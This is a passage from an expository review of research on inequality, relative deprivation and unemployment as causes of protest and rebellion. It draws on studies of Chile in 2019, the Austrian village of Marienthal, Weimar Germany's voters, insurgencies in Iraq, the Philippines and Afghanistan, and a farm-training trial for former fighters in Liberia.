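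Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose protests rise from 2 to 5 a week in counties where the rules tighten, and from 2 to 3 in similar counties where they don't. The researchers would attribute the extra 2 protests a week to the rules. States may tighten rules in response to events that themselves affect protest, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable.

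Stricter rules increased protests only in counties with high inequality. Iacoella and colleagues attribute most of the increase to worsening economic conditions in the most unequal counties. Stricter rules were also associated with more protests in very unequal counties that had voted Republican in 2016 and where people trusted the president less and were less satisfied with democracy.

If the interpretation is right, inequality and economic loss each have a larger effect when they occur together. Years of inequality alone could lead to little protest, as could a loss of income in a more equal county. This would help explain why studies that look for a separate effect of the Gini so often find little.

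The evidence is weaker for the role of inequality than for the role of the rules, because the rules changed from week to week while the study used each county's inequality from before the pandemic. Very unequal counties include many big cities, which have more students, more activist groups and denser housing, and any of these could make people more likely to protest during a lockdown. The killing of George Floyd also led to huge protests that year. Statistical controls for each week remove the average national response to such an event, but not a stronger response in particular cities.

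The study also does not show that lockdowns increased protest overall, because comparing strict counties with lenient ones leaves out anything that affected both, such as fear of infection.

### How well people judge the gap

*Misperceiving Inequality* (Vladimir Gimpelson and Daniel Treisman, 2018) used several large international surveys to show that people mostly don't know, even roughly, how unequal their society is. When respondents had to choose which of five diagrams best showed their own society, they did only slightly better than they would have by guessing. Most theories of inequality and revolt assume that people do have this rough knowledge. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, for example, the poor have to know what share of income the rich hold.

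The perceived level of inequality, but not the actual level, was strongly correlated with how much conflict people saw between rich and poor and with their support for redistribution. Gimpelson and Treisman conclude that most theories about the political effects of inequality should be about perceived inequality.

This is a good reason to expect weak results from the Gini, but unrest may itself shape perceptions of inequality. Someone who sees angry crowds on the news may conclude that the country is very unequal, which would explain part of the correlation between perceived inequality and unrest. Perceptions can also be inaccurate, and Bargain and colleagues cite some studies in which people underestimated inequality and others in which they overestimated it.

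People are also bad at judging their own income rank. Guillermo Cruces, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Martin Tetaz surveyed households in Argentina for *Biased perceptions of income distribution and preferences for redistribution* (2013) and found that many poor people overestimated their rank, while many richer people underestimated theirs. The researchers attribute these errors to people judging the whole country by the people they know. A poor man whose neighbors are all poor would think his income was average, and so would a surgeon whose friends are all surgeons.

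Similarly, the psychologist Séamus Power, quoted by LSE, says that people near the bottom of the richest 1 percent may feel deprived if they compare themselves with those near the top. Social media probably adds to this by showing people an idealized version of how others live.

Because of these errors, poor people are less likely to feel deprived than their incomes suggest, and comfortably off people are more likely to. If felt deprivation leads to protest, protesters may therefore be better off than average.

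### Who marched in Chile

In October 2019, a rise in Santiago's metro fares led large numbers of students to dodge them. The protests spread, and on October 25 about 1.2 million people gathered in the city. By the time the unrest faded, 36 people had died and more than 11,500 had been injured. Researchers recorded over 3,300 protests in roughly the last ten weeks of the year, compared with 1,100 in all of 2011, the previous peak year.

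The uprising in Chile followed a long fall in income inequality. The country's Gini coefficient dropped from 0.549 in 2000 to 0.465 in 2017, although the richest people's share of wealth rose. Chile, like Tocqueville's France, was improving on the usual measures when people revolted.

Bargain and colleagues used repeated interviews with the same Chileans since 2016 to study what protesters had thought beforehand. Their sample was 2,277 people of working age, excluding students and retirees. More than a quarter said they had protested in 2019, and about 80 percent of these were new to protesting. The protesters came mostly from the middle and upper-middle class. Their average age was 40, compared with 48 for non-protesters, and only 7 percent had little education, compared with 25 percent of non-protesters. Unemployed people were about 8 percentage points more likely to protest than otherwise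 similar people, but they made up only 8 percent of the protesters.

The survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (the bottom of Chilean society) to 10 (the top). Most chose 3, 4 or 5, whatever their income. The researchers subtracted this answer from a measure of the person's actual rank:

$$\text{social gap} = \text{actual rank} - \text{perceived rank}$$

A teacher in the eighth income tenth who places herself at 4 has a gap of 4. A laborer in the second who also places himself at 4 has a gap of −2. The two scales don't match exactly, so a gap of zero doesn't mean someone has judged their position accurately. But a larger gap means a person feels lower relative to their actual position.

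People with a larger gap in 2018 were more likely to protest in 2019. A gap one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) larger was associated with a 3.6 to 5.6 percentage point higher chance of protesting, depending on whether the researchers measured actual rank by income, occupation or a mix that included education. Since 29 percent of people in this comparison protested, that is a relative increase of 12 to 19 percent. People whose gap had widened between 2017 and 2018 were also more likely to protest.

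Controlling for anger at the cost of living, the sense that incomes and taxes were unfair, political views and whether friends or family had protested shrank the effect to between 2.6 and 3.9 points. People whose friends or family took part were 17 points more likely to protest. Some of that gap reflects influence, as threshold models would predict, but people also choose friends who share their politics. Even with all these factors, the model explained only about 17 percent of the variation in who protested.

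There is a problem with how to interpret the gap. It combines actual and perceived rank, and people of higher actual rank protested more anyway. Write $O$ for actual rank and $S$ for perceived rank, and suppose that the gap has an effect $\beta$ and actual rank has a separate effect $\gamma$. Then

$$\beta(O - S) + \gamma O = (\beta + \gamma)O - \beta S$$

Once a model fully accounts for actual rank, $\beta$ can only come from perceived rank. But Bargain and colleagues found that perceived rank added nothing to their predictions once the model included income tenths. Some of the headline effect may therefore come from actual rank, which a control for income captures only in part. Consistent with this, the effect of the occupation-based gap fell from 3.9 points to 1.2 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for occupation itself. The other two versions of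 the gap kept more of their effect, at 3.0 and 4.4 points. Sorting people into detailed gap categories also improved the predictions even when the model included income tenths, so the two ranks together may contain some information that neither has alone.

Bargain and colleagues also compared each person's answers over time, from 2016 to 2019, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as personality. People were 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points more likely to protest when their gap was one standard deviation larger. But most of the 2019 interviews took place after the protests, and marching against an elite could easily make people rate their own position lower. The researchers don't claim that the gap causes protest.

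The gap was about equally good at predicting whether people posted about the protests, banged pots in support or marched in the street. It was a weaker and sometimes insignificant predictor of whether they thought violence was justified. Frustrated status may therefore help explain why a million people marched, but not why some of them burned metro stations.

The social gap also works poorly for people who lose their jobs. Suppose a lawyer in the ninth income decile places herself at 6, then loses her career, falls to the third decile and places herself at 3. Her gap shrinks from 3 to 0, so she would count as less frustrated than before, even though she has lost a great deal compared with her own past. The social gap leaves out this kind of loss, which is part of relative deprivation theory.

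### Resentment and shared grievance

The social gap leaves out resentment, which is part of the definition of relative deprivation. In *Relative Deprivation* (2012), Heather Smith, Thomas Pettigrew and colleagues tested how much such measurement choices matter. Their meta-analysis pooled the results of 210 earlier studies with about 186,000 respondents. Those studies covered outcomes from protest to crime and illness, and their results had often been weak and inconsistent.

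Smith and colleagues found stronger relationships in studies that measured anger or resentment as well as the belief that one has less. A person can agree that "people like me earn less than others" without resenting it, as a nurse might who knows that surgeons earn more. Studies that measured only the comparison grouped such people with those who were furious, which weakened the measured relationships.

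Relationships were also stronger when the grievance and the outcome both concerned the group or both concerned the individual. The belief that one's group gets less than it deserves better predicts collective action, such as protest, while the belief that one has personally fallen behind better predicts individual outcomes, such as stress. Runciman distinguished these two grievances in 1966, but many later studies used one to predict the outcomes of the other.

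This suggests that poor measurement caused much of the early disappointment with relative deprivation. It also gives a reason to expect larger effects than the Chilean study found, because that study's measure, the social gap, is personal and leaves out anger. The result means that it matters how people explain their failure to find work. A graduate has a personal grievance if she thinks she interviews badly, but a shared one if she thinks employers have shut out her whole generation.

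But resentment overlaps with the support for protest it is supposed to explain. People who say they are angry about how the government treats their group have nearly said that they sympathize with a protest against it, so the stronger correlation is probably due partly to asking similar questions. People who have already joined a movement may also have learned there to see their problems as a group injustice, as McCarthy and Zald would expect skilled organizers to teach them.

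### Experiments that change how deprived people feel

Randomized experiments avoid the problem of reverse causation. Andrew Healy, Katrina Kosec and Cecilia Hyunjung Mo tested Tocqueville's idea with one in Pakistan in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Economic Development, Mobility, and Political Discontent* (2017). During face-to-face interviews, they subtly changed how well off some participants felt compared with other people, how easy those participants thought it was to move up in society, or both.

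Such experiments often make people feel poorer by changing the brackets in a question about income. If the lowest bracket ends at 5,000 rupees, someone who earns 10,000 picks one in the middle of the list. If the lowest bracket ends at 20,000, the same person has to pick it, even though their income hasn't changed.

Discontent with the government rose when people felt relatively poor and also believed that mobility was high. This fits Runciman's feasibility condition. It also suggests that people may be angrier about losing ground in a booming economy than in a stagnant one.

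The economist Albert Hirschman had suggested that people could at first be pleased to see others get ahead. A driver stuck in a traffic jam is glad when the next lane starts to move, because it suggests that his own will move soon. He becomes angry only if it never does. The Pakistani result doesn't refute this, since the participants who became discontented already felt behind. But an experiment within a single interview can't show how long either reaction lasts.

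A more direct approach is to tell people their true rank. In the Argentine survey, Cruces and colleagues told a random group of respondents where they stood in the income distribution. Those who had overestimated their rank then wanted more redistribution. Bargain and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which people who learned that they ranked higher than they had thought became less supportive of redistribution.

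Christopher Hoy and Franziska Mager (2021) repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Why Are Relatively Poor People Not More Supportive of Redistribution?* They surveyed over 30,000 people in ten countries and told half of them their position in the national income distribution. People who learned they were poorer than they had thought did not become more supportive of redistribution, and they became less concerned about inequality.

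Hoy and Mager suggest that people judge what is acceptable for others by their own standard of living. A woman who thinks she is in the middle of the income distribution may imagine that the poor live far worse than she does. If she learns that she is one of the poor herself, she may conclude that the poor live better than she thought and that poverty in her country isn't so bad.

This study is larger and broader than the Argentine one, so it is more informative about people in general. It is evidence against the idea that people would rise up if they only knew how little they had. It is less informative about relative deprivation in the full sense, because learning their rank does not in itself give people a reason to think the ranking is unfair. A message that the rich had got ahead by cheating might have had a different effect.

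### Revolt in the laboratory

Laboratory games measure what people do with real money instead of what they say. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. A purely selfish person would accept any positive offer, but many players refuse offers of less than about a fifth of the sum. They give up money to deny the other player an unfair gain. Poor people would have to make roughly the same choice to support a revolution that destroys output.

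*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Sally Blount, 1995) found that people in these games would accept smaller amounts when chance determined the division than when another player who stood to gain had chosen it. If this applies outside the laboratory, people who blame their losses on an impersonal process should be less willing to fight over them than people who blame someone who profits.

In the ultimatum game, a single player can destroy the whole sum, so the game leaves out the problem of acting together. Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui (2007) studied that problem in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game*. In their game, a leader can take money from two other players. Each of the two can pay to resist, but resistance works only if both do. When the two victims could not communicate, leaders refrained from taking money only 7 percent of the time. When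 the victims could exchange nonbinding messages about whether they planned to resist, leaders refrained 25 to 37 percent of the time. But leaders who could see the messages also used them to decide whom to target.

These results support Apolte's objection that a shared interest is not enough, and they suggest that even non-binding messages can help people overcome the problem. They also show why a government might want to read those messages. But the players, typically students, risk only a few dollars. They don't face arrest, and they don't have to live with the other players afterwards. The games are good evidence that unfairness and communication can matter, but they can't show how much either matters when people risk arrest.

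### From an answer to a march

Most of this evidence measures attitudes, and few people who sympathize with a cause ever protest for it. In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers*, Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema (1987) studied a community near Amsterdam before a large peace demonstration in The Hague in 1983. About three-quarters of the residents sympathized with the cause, roughly one in ten intended to go, and about 4 percent went.

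Suppose an experiment raised the share of people who intend to protest from 10 to 12 percent. If 40 percent of those who intend to protest do so, as in the Dutch case, attendance would rise from 4 to 4.8 percent. The real increase would probably be smaller, because newly persuaded people are likely to be less committed than the rest. The experiments in Pakistan and across ten countries measured opinions about the government or redistribution, not intention to protest, so they can't be used to estimate turnout. They are still useful evidence about whether deprivation makes people discontented, which is the first step in Gurr's theory.

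The Chilean survey is more informative about action because it asked what people had done, and its share of protesters matched that in a separate survey. The best-measured personal grievance changed the chance of marching by only a few percentage points, while having friends or family who marched was associated with a much larger difference. This fits the view that attitudes determine who might join a protest, and that contacts and circumstances determine which of those people do.

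Surveys can also underestimate unrest. Some people hide their opposition, as Kuran argued, and others don't know what they would do until a crowd forms. Four out of five Chilean protesters in 2019 had not protested in the survey's earlier years, so a forecast based on their past behavior would have missed most of them.

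## How unemployed people have behaved politically

When Chileans protested in 2019, unemployed people were more likely to march than otherwise similar people with jobs, but the unemployed were a small minority of the population. By contrast, in the Austrian village of Marienthal in early 1932, more than three-quarters of families had nobody in work.

Marienthal, a village about twenty miles from Vienna, had grown up around a textile factory that closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. Socialists at the time disagreed about whether long unemployment would make workers revolutionary or apathetic. Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, suggested studying the village to find out. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel reported in *Marienthal* that unemployment had made the villagers apathetic.

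### A village without work

Ten psychologists spent about 120 working days in total in Marienthal in late 1931 and early 1932. None of them could come only to observe, so they gave out clothes, taught dressmaking and gymnastics, held a free clinic and joined political groups of every persuasion. They also checked what they heard against records. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, gives the example of school lunches, about which they had received contradictory reports. A count showed that the lunches depended on when relief was paid. On the day before the fortnightly payment, half of the 38 children had dry bread or nothing, and on the day after it 36 of them had a proper lunch.

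Of the village's 478 families, 367 had nobody in work. Relief supported all but nine of these. A family's income was typically about a quarter of normal wages. As unemployment went on, relief shrank and eventually stopped.

People with so much free time might have read more and become more active in politics. They did much less of both.

| What the researchers counted | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Books borrowed from the workers' library, 1929–31 | −49% |
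| Subscriptions to the *Arbeiterzeitung*, a serious Social Democratic daily, 1927–30 | −60% |
| Subscriptions to a lighter paper with the same politics | −27% |
| Members of the Social Democratic Party, 1927–31 | −33% |
| Members of the German nationalist athletic club, 1927–31 | −52% |
| Members of the workers' cycling club, 1927–31 | No change |
| Members of the cremation society, 1927–31 | +19% |

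Cost explains little of this decline. The library had stopped charging, the political groups had cut their fees to almost nothing for unemployed members, and the *Arbeiterzeitung* had a special rate for the unemployed. The lighter paper cost more than twice as much and lost fewer readers. The clubs that kept their members offered financial benefits, such as bicycle insurance or a paid funeral. Some of the decline must be due to people moving away, but their leaving can't explain why those who stayed borrowed half as many books each.

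Their party loyalties hardly changed. The Social Democrats won 80 percent of the vote in 1929 and 79 percent in 1932. Turnout stayed above 90 percent, though voting was compulsory. But between elections, people stopped acting on their opinions. Only seven of the 37 members of the Young Socialist Workers were unemployed, and one of the group's officers gave up politics when he lost his job.

Villagers directed some of their former political hostility at their neighbors. Anyone caught earning money could lose their relief, and one man lost his for playing the mouth organ for money. Villagers sent the authorities 9 anonymous reports of such work in 1928–29 and 28 in 1930–31. Of those 28, 21 were unfounded.

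They also came to want less. Lazarsfeld compared the Christmas wishes of Marienthal's children with those of classmates from villages with less unemployment. The gifts the Marienthal children wanted would have cost 1.50 schillings on average, compared with 4 schillings for the other children. On Runciman's definition, people are relatively deprived only of things they want and think they could have. If their wants shrink along with their incomes, their relative deprivation may not grow.

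Lazarsfeld also reports that attitudes varied with income. People the team called "unbroken", because they still made plans, had an average of 34 schillings a month. The "resigned" had 30 and the "broken" 23. So poverty may have caused much of the apathy that the study is famous for attributing to idleness, although energetic people may also have been better at finding extra income. Workers displaced by automation might therefore keep more of the energy that protest requires if they received generous payments.

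The size of each group is uncertain. In an early summary, Lazarsfeld classified 39 percent of people as broken, while Beaumont's (1934) abstract of the finished book, *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal*, gives 8 percent for the two most hopeless groups. The difference may depend on which families the team counted. Lazarsfeld later admitted that the team developed its categories by intuition. In both versions, though, the resigned are the largest group.

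### What the observers may have missed

Some historians object that middle-class visitors saw the hunger and despair they expected and overlooked protest. Membership lists also don't record crowds that gather outside welfare offices without anyone organizing them. *Denn das Stempeln is’ uns lieber, als das Schuften auf der Welt!*, a study of the unemployed in Weimar Germany (1919–1933), describes many protests by unemployed people, who organized both within the labor movement and on their own. It argues that historians have forgotten most of this activity.

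The objection seems stronger for Germany than for Marienthal. The Marienthal researchers had socialist sympathies and would probably have been pleased to find a revolt. They also knew that the calm in the village contradicted "everything that is happening in Germany". They considered whether the village was calm because everyone was in the same position, with few better-off neighbors to resent. This explanation fits the finding by Wei and colleagues that protest is more common where rich and poor areas lie side by side. It also means the village is a poor guide to a city where half the people on a street have lost their jobs.

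Hayburn's *The National Unemployed Workers' Movement, 1921-36* describes the movement as the only body that tried to mobilize unemployed people in Britain between the wars. It began in 1921 and survived into the Second World War, although the Labour Party and the Trades Union Congress refused any contact with it after 1926. It never recruited more than a small fraction of the unemployed. But when new government rules cut many people's payments in early 1935, very large crowds protested, especially in South Wales, and the government suspended the cuts. Evidently, people who had been unemployed for a long time could still act when the state took away something they already had and an organization was there to help.

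### Who turned to extremes in Weimar Germany

German output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1932. The Nazis' support rose from less than 3 percent of eligible voters in December 1924 to 31 percent in July 1932. But King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, found that the unemployed were less likely than average to vote Nazi. Unemployed voters leaned towards the Communists and, in Protestant areas, also towards the Social Democrats.

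The ballot was secret, so researchers have to infer how the unemployed voted from district totals. These can mislead, because the Nazi vote can be higher where unemployment is higher even if no unemployed person votes Nazi. Suppose that 10 of every 100 voters in one town are unemployed and 20 vote Nazi, while in another town 30 are unemployed and 40 vote Nazi. All the unemployed in both towns could be voting Communist, with the extra Nazi votes in the second town coming from shopkeepers whose customers have run out of money.

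Arithmetic does set some limits. In a town with $V$ voters, $U$ of them unemployed, and $N$ Nazi votes,

$$\max(0,\;U+N-V)\;\le\;\text{unemployed Nazi voters}\;\le\;\min(U,\;N)$$

In the second town, any number of the 30 unemployed people, from none to all, could have voted Nazi. If 85 people there had voted Nazi, at least 15 of the unemployed must have done so. King and colleagues combined limits like these from 681 districts with a statistical model that estimates the most likely values within them.

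The strongest Nazi support came from people King and colleagues call the working poor, who had lost income in the Depression but were in little danger of unemployment. They were mainly self-employed people, such as shopkeepers, artisans and small farmers, along with domestic workers and people who helped in a family business. Catholic domestic workers, however, often stayed loyal to the Catholic parties. King and colleagues explain the difference between the working poor and the unemployed by what each party offered. The Communists aimed their policies at the unemployed, while shopkeepers had property to lose under communism and liked the Nazis' promises to small business.

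The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. For each district, the model has to derive 30 numbers from 11 known totals. It estimates that over 90 percent of self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932, which is hard to believe when almost a fifth of all eligible Germans did not vote or voted for a minor party. It also shows strong support for the Social Democrats and the Catholic parties among self-employed people in Catholic areas with high unemployment, a result King and colleagues could not explain. But the pattern fits earlier studies, which also found that unemployed people who turned against the government mostly turned to the Communists.

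So unemployed Germans were hardly apathetic. The Communist Party wanted a revolution, and by 1932 most of its members were out of work. Many unemployed men also joined the Nazis' paramilitary force, however the unemployed as a whole voted. In a foreword to the American edition of Jahoda and colleagues' book, Lazarsfeld suggested that the early Nazi movement succeeded partly because it housed unemployed men in barracks and kept them busy with military training. He thought this gave them back the structure that the men of Marienthal had lost.

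The German case also shows that mass unemployment can radicalize people who still have work. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, which compared countries between the wars, found that support for far-right parties depended on how the economy had done over the longer run, not only on a bad year or two. This finding can be reconciled with Marienthal, because a long slump could make the unemployed more passive and the rest of the country more extreme.

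### How willingness to protest changes with time

Psychologists have since asked Bauer's question more generally. Some theories hold that people who lose control of their lives fight to regain it, and others that they give up. They might also fight at first and give up later. *Prolonged unemployment is associated with control loss* (Soral, Bukowski and colleagues, 2024) tested these possibilities on 748 unemployed Poles and 307 employed Poles matched to them by age, sex, education and place of residence.

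One set of questions measured people's willingness to sign a petition, join a boycott, attend a legal demonstration, take part in an illegal strike or protest in some other way. The longer people had been out of work, the less willing they were. The data were about 27 times as likely under a steady trend as under no trend. Soral and colleagues also looked for an early burst of activity among people unemployed for a month or less, but found no sign of one.

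People who had been out of work longer were more inclined to blame governments, big corporations and other powerful groups for unemployment, and less inclined to blame the unemployed themselves. This went with less willingness to act, although in Gurr's theory blaming the authorities is a step towards political violence. Those out of work longer also agreed somewhat more with antidemocratic statements, such as that the army should run the country. A leader who wanted to weaken democracy might benefit from such people even if they never marched.

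In an article for Serwis Naukowy UW, a University of Warsaw news site, Soral suggests that the unemployed may also become less willing to vote, though the survey didn't measure this. Similarly, The Society Pages' *unemployment and disengagement* (2009) quotes Thomas Sander and Robert Putnam, who concluded from twenty years of monthly US surveys that unemployment weakens people's ties to their community, sometimes permanently.

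Soral and colleagues compared different people at a single point in time, so they can't show that unemployment made anyone passive. Passive people may lose their jobs more often and take longer to find new ones. If so, the people still unemployed after a year would be unusually passive even if unemployment had no effect on them. Mass displacement would put many confident and active people out of work, so the long-term unemployed would differ less from other people.

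The survey also asked about protest in general, whereas the Chilean survey asked about a real uprising, which unemployed people were more likely than others to have joined. People who would never start a protest may still join one that is already large, as threshold models predict.

### Unemployment and attacks in three wars

Economists most expect unemployment to matter in armed rebellion, because people with jobs would have to give up a wage to fight. Berman and colleagues tested this with military records of attacks on government and allied forces. The records covered 148,546 incidents in Iraq between 2004 and 2007, about 22,000 in the Philippines between 1997 and 2006, and more than 360 Afghan districts in 2008 and 2009. They compared each area with itself over time.

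In all three countries, there tended to be fewer attacks when unemployment was higher. The evidence from Iraq and Afghanistan is weak for each country alone, but together the three results rule out a positive link with high confidence. This is surprising because fighting destroys jobs, which should make unemployment and violence rise together even if unemployed people never joined the rebels. Unemployment had no clear relationship with insurgent attacks that killed civilians.

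Berman and colleagues consider three explanations: the army can buy tips more cheaply in poor areas, security measures prevent attacks but put people out of work, and armed groups fight harder for places with more worth taking (predation).

To choose between these explanations, Berman and colleagues looked at how often attacks on soldiers also killed civilians. Insurgents usually try to avoid this, because angry civilians talk to the army. In Iraq, about 92 percent of attacks on troops killed no civilians. An insurgent who can watch the road can choose when to set off a bomb, but one who fears informers or patrols may have to leave a bomb triggered by a sensor, which is more likely to kill a passerby. In crowded districts of Iraq, attacks were less precise when unemployment was higher, and the same was true in the Philippines over the whole period. This result fits both cheaper information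 and tighter security, so it can't distinguish between them, and it doesn't test predation.

Security measures introduced in 2007 seem unlikely to explain the negative link between unemployment and attacks. That year the US military sent extra troops to Baghdad and walled off neighborhoods, which could have reduced both attacks and jobs. But the link already existed in 2004–05, and it was weaker in the period that included the extra troops.

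All of this evidence comes from areas within countries that were already at war. Unemployment could make a war more likely to start but have little effect on the number of attacks in a district once the war is under way. The number of attacks is also an imperfect measure of the number of rebels, because a group with plenty of recruits may lack explosives or somewhere to hide. A correlation also can't show what would happen if someone created jobs, so a trial that offered former fighters in Liberia help with farming is a more direct test.

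Other research gives the opportunity-cost theory more support. Berman and colleagues cite studies in which American crime rose with unemployment. They also cite Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, who found that violence in Colombia fell when farm prices rose, but increased in oil regions when oil prices rose. Higher farm prices raise wages because farming employs many people, whereas oil employs so few that higher prices mostly increase what there is to steal. If this is right, the effect of an economic boom on violence depends on whether ordinary workers benefit.

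### Young men with nothing to do

Warnings about unemployment and unrest often focus on idle young men. The best-known test, Henrik Urdal's *A Clash of Generations?* (2006), covers 1950 to 2000. Urdal found that the risk of armed conflict rose by about 4 percent for each percentage point increase in the share of the adult population aged 15 to 24. Terrorism and riots were also more common in countries with large young populations.

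Two influential earlier studies of civil war had found no such effect. Urdal blamed their measure of youth, which was a share of the whole population rather than of adults. Suppose that people aged 15 to 24 make up 20 percent of the population in each of two countries, but children under 15 make up 45 percent in the first and 25 percent in the second. Young people are then 36 percent of adults in the first country (20/55) and only 27 percent in the second (20/75). They therefore face more competition from one another in the first country, but the older measure is 20 percent in both.

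Even so, Urdal's measure counts young people whether or not they have jobs. Countries with many young people also tend to be poor and badly governed, and statistical controls only partly account for that. Goldstone's forecasting team tested the share of young people as a predictor and did not keep it. The finding also has limited relevance to rich countries, where young people are a much smaller share of adults. In the United States, about one adult in six is between 15 and 24.

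In *Breaking the Waves?* (2009), Bilal Barakat and Urdal found that large groups of young men were more likely to raise the risk of conflict where few of them had been to secondary school. The opportunity-cost theory predicts this, because schooling raises the wage that a rebel gives up, provided there are jobs that pay educated workers more.

### Schooling without jobs

In *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (2012), Filipe Campante and Davin Chor examined what happens when there aren't enough jobs for educated people. Several Arab countries had expanded schooling faster than almost anywhere else since 1980, while their job markets stayed weak. In Tunisia in 2010, nearly a quarter of university graduates in the labor force were unemployed, compared with 13 percent of the whole labor force.

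In surveys from many countries, Campante and Chor found that people who earned less than others with similar schooling and backgrounds were more likely to have joined demonstrations, strikes or the occupation of buildings. They explain this by opportunity cost. Education teaches skills such as writing, speaking and organizing, which are useful both at work and in politics. If employers won't pay much for these skills, people give up little income by using them in politics instead. Resentment would lead to the same pattern, since these people earn less than their schooling led them to expect. People who care a lot about politics may also choose work that pays less. Campante and Chor argue that neither alternative is likely to be the whole explanation, but surveys like these can't fully separate the three.

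The theory explains some of the Arab uprisings better than the popular explanation, youth unemployment. Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian fruit vendor whose self-immolation set them off, had not finished high school, although early reports described him as an unemployed graduate. He was trying to keep his work, and was protesting because officials had confiscated his goods. In *Explaining Divergent Revolutionary Coalitions* (2015), Mark Beissinger, Amaney Jamal and Kevin Mazur used surveys taken soon after the uprisings to study who had taken part. About 8 percent of Egyptians and 16 percent of Tunisians said they had. In Egypt the participants were mostly middle-aged and middle class, and many were professionals. In Tunisia they were younger and more varied, and included students, workers and the unemployed.

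### The youth-led protests of 2025

A new wave of protests led by people in their teens and twenties began in 2024 and spread in 2025. In Bangladesh in 2024, students protested against a quota that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. The prime minister fled the country that August. Bangladesh is the clearest case in which the protesters' original demand was about work, specifically secure jobs for graduates.

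The 2025 cases fit the pattern less well. Nepal's government blocked most large social media platforms that September, while posts about the expensive lives of politicians' children were spreading. Police shot 19 protesters dead on the first day of large protests, and the prime minister resigned the next day. More than 70 people died in all. Later that month, young people in Madagascar began to protest about cuts to water and electricity. An army unit joined them in October, the president fled, and the army took power. In Morocco, a group that organized on the chat platform Discord demanded better hospitals and schools and objected to spending on stadiums for the 2030 World Cup. The government stayed in office and promised more money for hospitals and schools.

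Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 was about 36 percent in Morocco and about 20 percent in Nepal. Official unemployment is low in Madagascar because hardly anyone can afford to go without some kind of work. Morocco had the highest rate but kept its government, while Nepal and Madagascar lost theirs. Youth unemployment had been high for years in Morocco and Nepal, so it can't explain the timing of the protests, though it may have made them larger. In all three countries, the protesters complained mainly about corruption, public services and officials who lived well at their expense. National unemployment rates don't measure how many protesters were unemployed.

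### Why the unemployed are quiet in some places and not in others

Studies seem to conflict partly because they measured different forms of politics. Unemployed Germans could vote Communist with little effort. Joining a demonstration takes more effort, and an armed group also needs weapons and safety from informers. Unemployment could therefore increase support for radical parties while reducing both protest and attacks.

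Most of the surveys are about unemployed people, but many claims about mass unemployment are about the whole population. Suppose that 10 percent of people with jobs and 5 percent of unemployed people protest in a given year. If unemployment rises from 5 to 25 percent and nothing else changes, the share of people who protest falls from 9.75 to 8.75 percent. But if fear of losing their jobs raises the share of employed people who protest from 10 to 13 percent, the total rises to 11 percent. Unrest could therefore grow in a country even if its unemployed people were as passive as those in Marienthal. The voters who moved most strongly towards the Nazis had mostly kept their work but lost much of their income.

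How long people are unemployed probably matters too, but the evidence is weaker than Marienthal's fame suggests. The village had been without work for about two years, but its income had also been falling throughout. In Poland, willingness to protest was lower at each later stage of unemployment, though this may reflect differences in who stays unemployed. None of these studies followed the same people for years from the day they lost their jobs and recorded whether they protested.

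Expectations may explain more, since the mill workers of Marienthal had learned to want less, while Arab graduates who had been promised office jobs still wanted them. Jahoda and colleagues noticed that villagers who had once been especially well off reacted differently from the rest, but didn't have the money to study this. Professionals who lost their careers to AI would at first resemble the graduates more than the mill workers, because they would have high expectations and useful political skills. They might come to resemble the mill workers if nothing changed for several years.

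Organization matters in nearly all of these cases. The Communist parties and the British unemployed movement gave unemployed people somewhere to go and something to do. In Marienthal, the factory had been the center of social life, and the groups around it lost members after it closed. The protests in Morocco suggest that a chat server can now replace a factory or a union hall as a place to plan a march, though it may be less useful for what comes after the march. In Madagascar, young people with phones brought down a president, but the army, which was already organized, took power.

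## Trials and policy changes that gave people work or money

Most studies of unemployed people compare those who have lost work with those who haven't, and the two groups may differ in ways researchers can't see. Some aid agencies have instead allocated training or money by lottery, and some governments have introduced or cut support at different times in different places. These cases help show why work might keep people peaceful, which could be because it takes up their time, gives them an income, or gives them something to lose. A government could replace displaced workers' income with a payment, but the payment wouldn't take up their time, and if it were unconditional, they couldn't lose it by rebelling.

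### Farm training for former fighters

Five years after Liberia's second civil war ended in 2003, about 9,000 former fighters were still making a living from illegal mining, logging and rubber tapping in remote areas. The charity Action on Armed Violence offered some of them, along with other men it considered a security risk, help to start farming. *Can employment reduce lawlessness and rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2014) evaluated the program with a randomized trial of 1,123 men. About three-quarters had belonged to an armed faction, though only 17 percent said they had been on the front lines.

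A lottery gave 640 of the men a place, and nearly three-quarters of them attended. They spent three or four months at a residential center, where they learned to grow crops and raise animals. Former fighters also taught them to manage anger and settle disputes. The charity then took each man to a community of his choice, helped him get access to land, and promised him tools and supplies worth about $125. The whole program cost about $1,275 per person. Interviewers found 91 percent of all the men in the lottery 14 months after the training ended.

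Men in the control group worked 49 hours a week, including almost 16 hours of illicit work. Attending the program reduced illicit work by 3.7 hours a week and increased farming by about 4 hours. Few men gave up illicit work entirely. Total working hours hardly changed, so a lack of free time can't explain why the men did less illicit work. The men who attended were somewhat better off, mostly in land, housing and household goods. Their cash earnings were about $12 a month higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

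The interviews coincided with a short war in neighboring Côte d'Ivoire in early 2011. Recruiters offered experienced Liberian fighters $500 to $1,500 to join. Blattman and Annan asked about 12 signs of involvement, from talking to a former commander to planning to go and fight. The average man in the control group reported 0.94 of them, and attending the program reduced this by about a quarter. Attending also reduced the share who said they would go for $1,000 from 8 percent to about 4 percent. As far as the researchers know, nobody in either group went, because the war ended suddenly in April. The trial therefore measured only interest in fighting.

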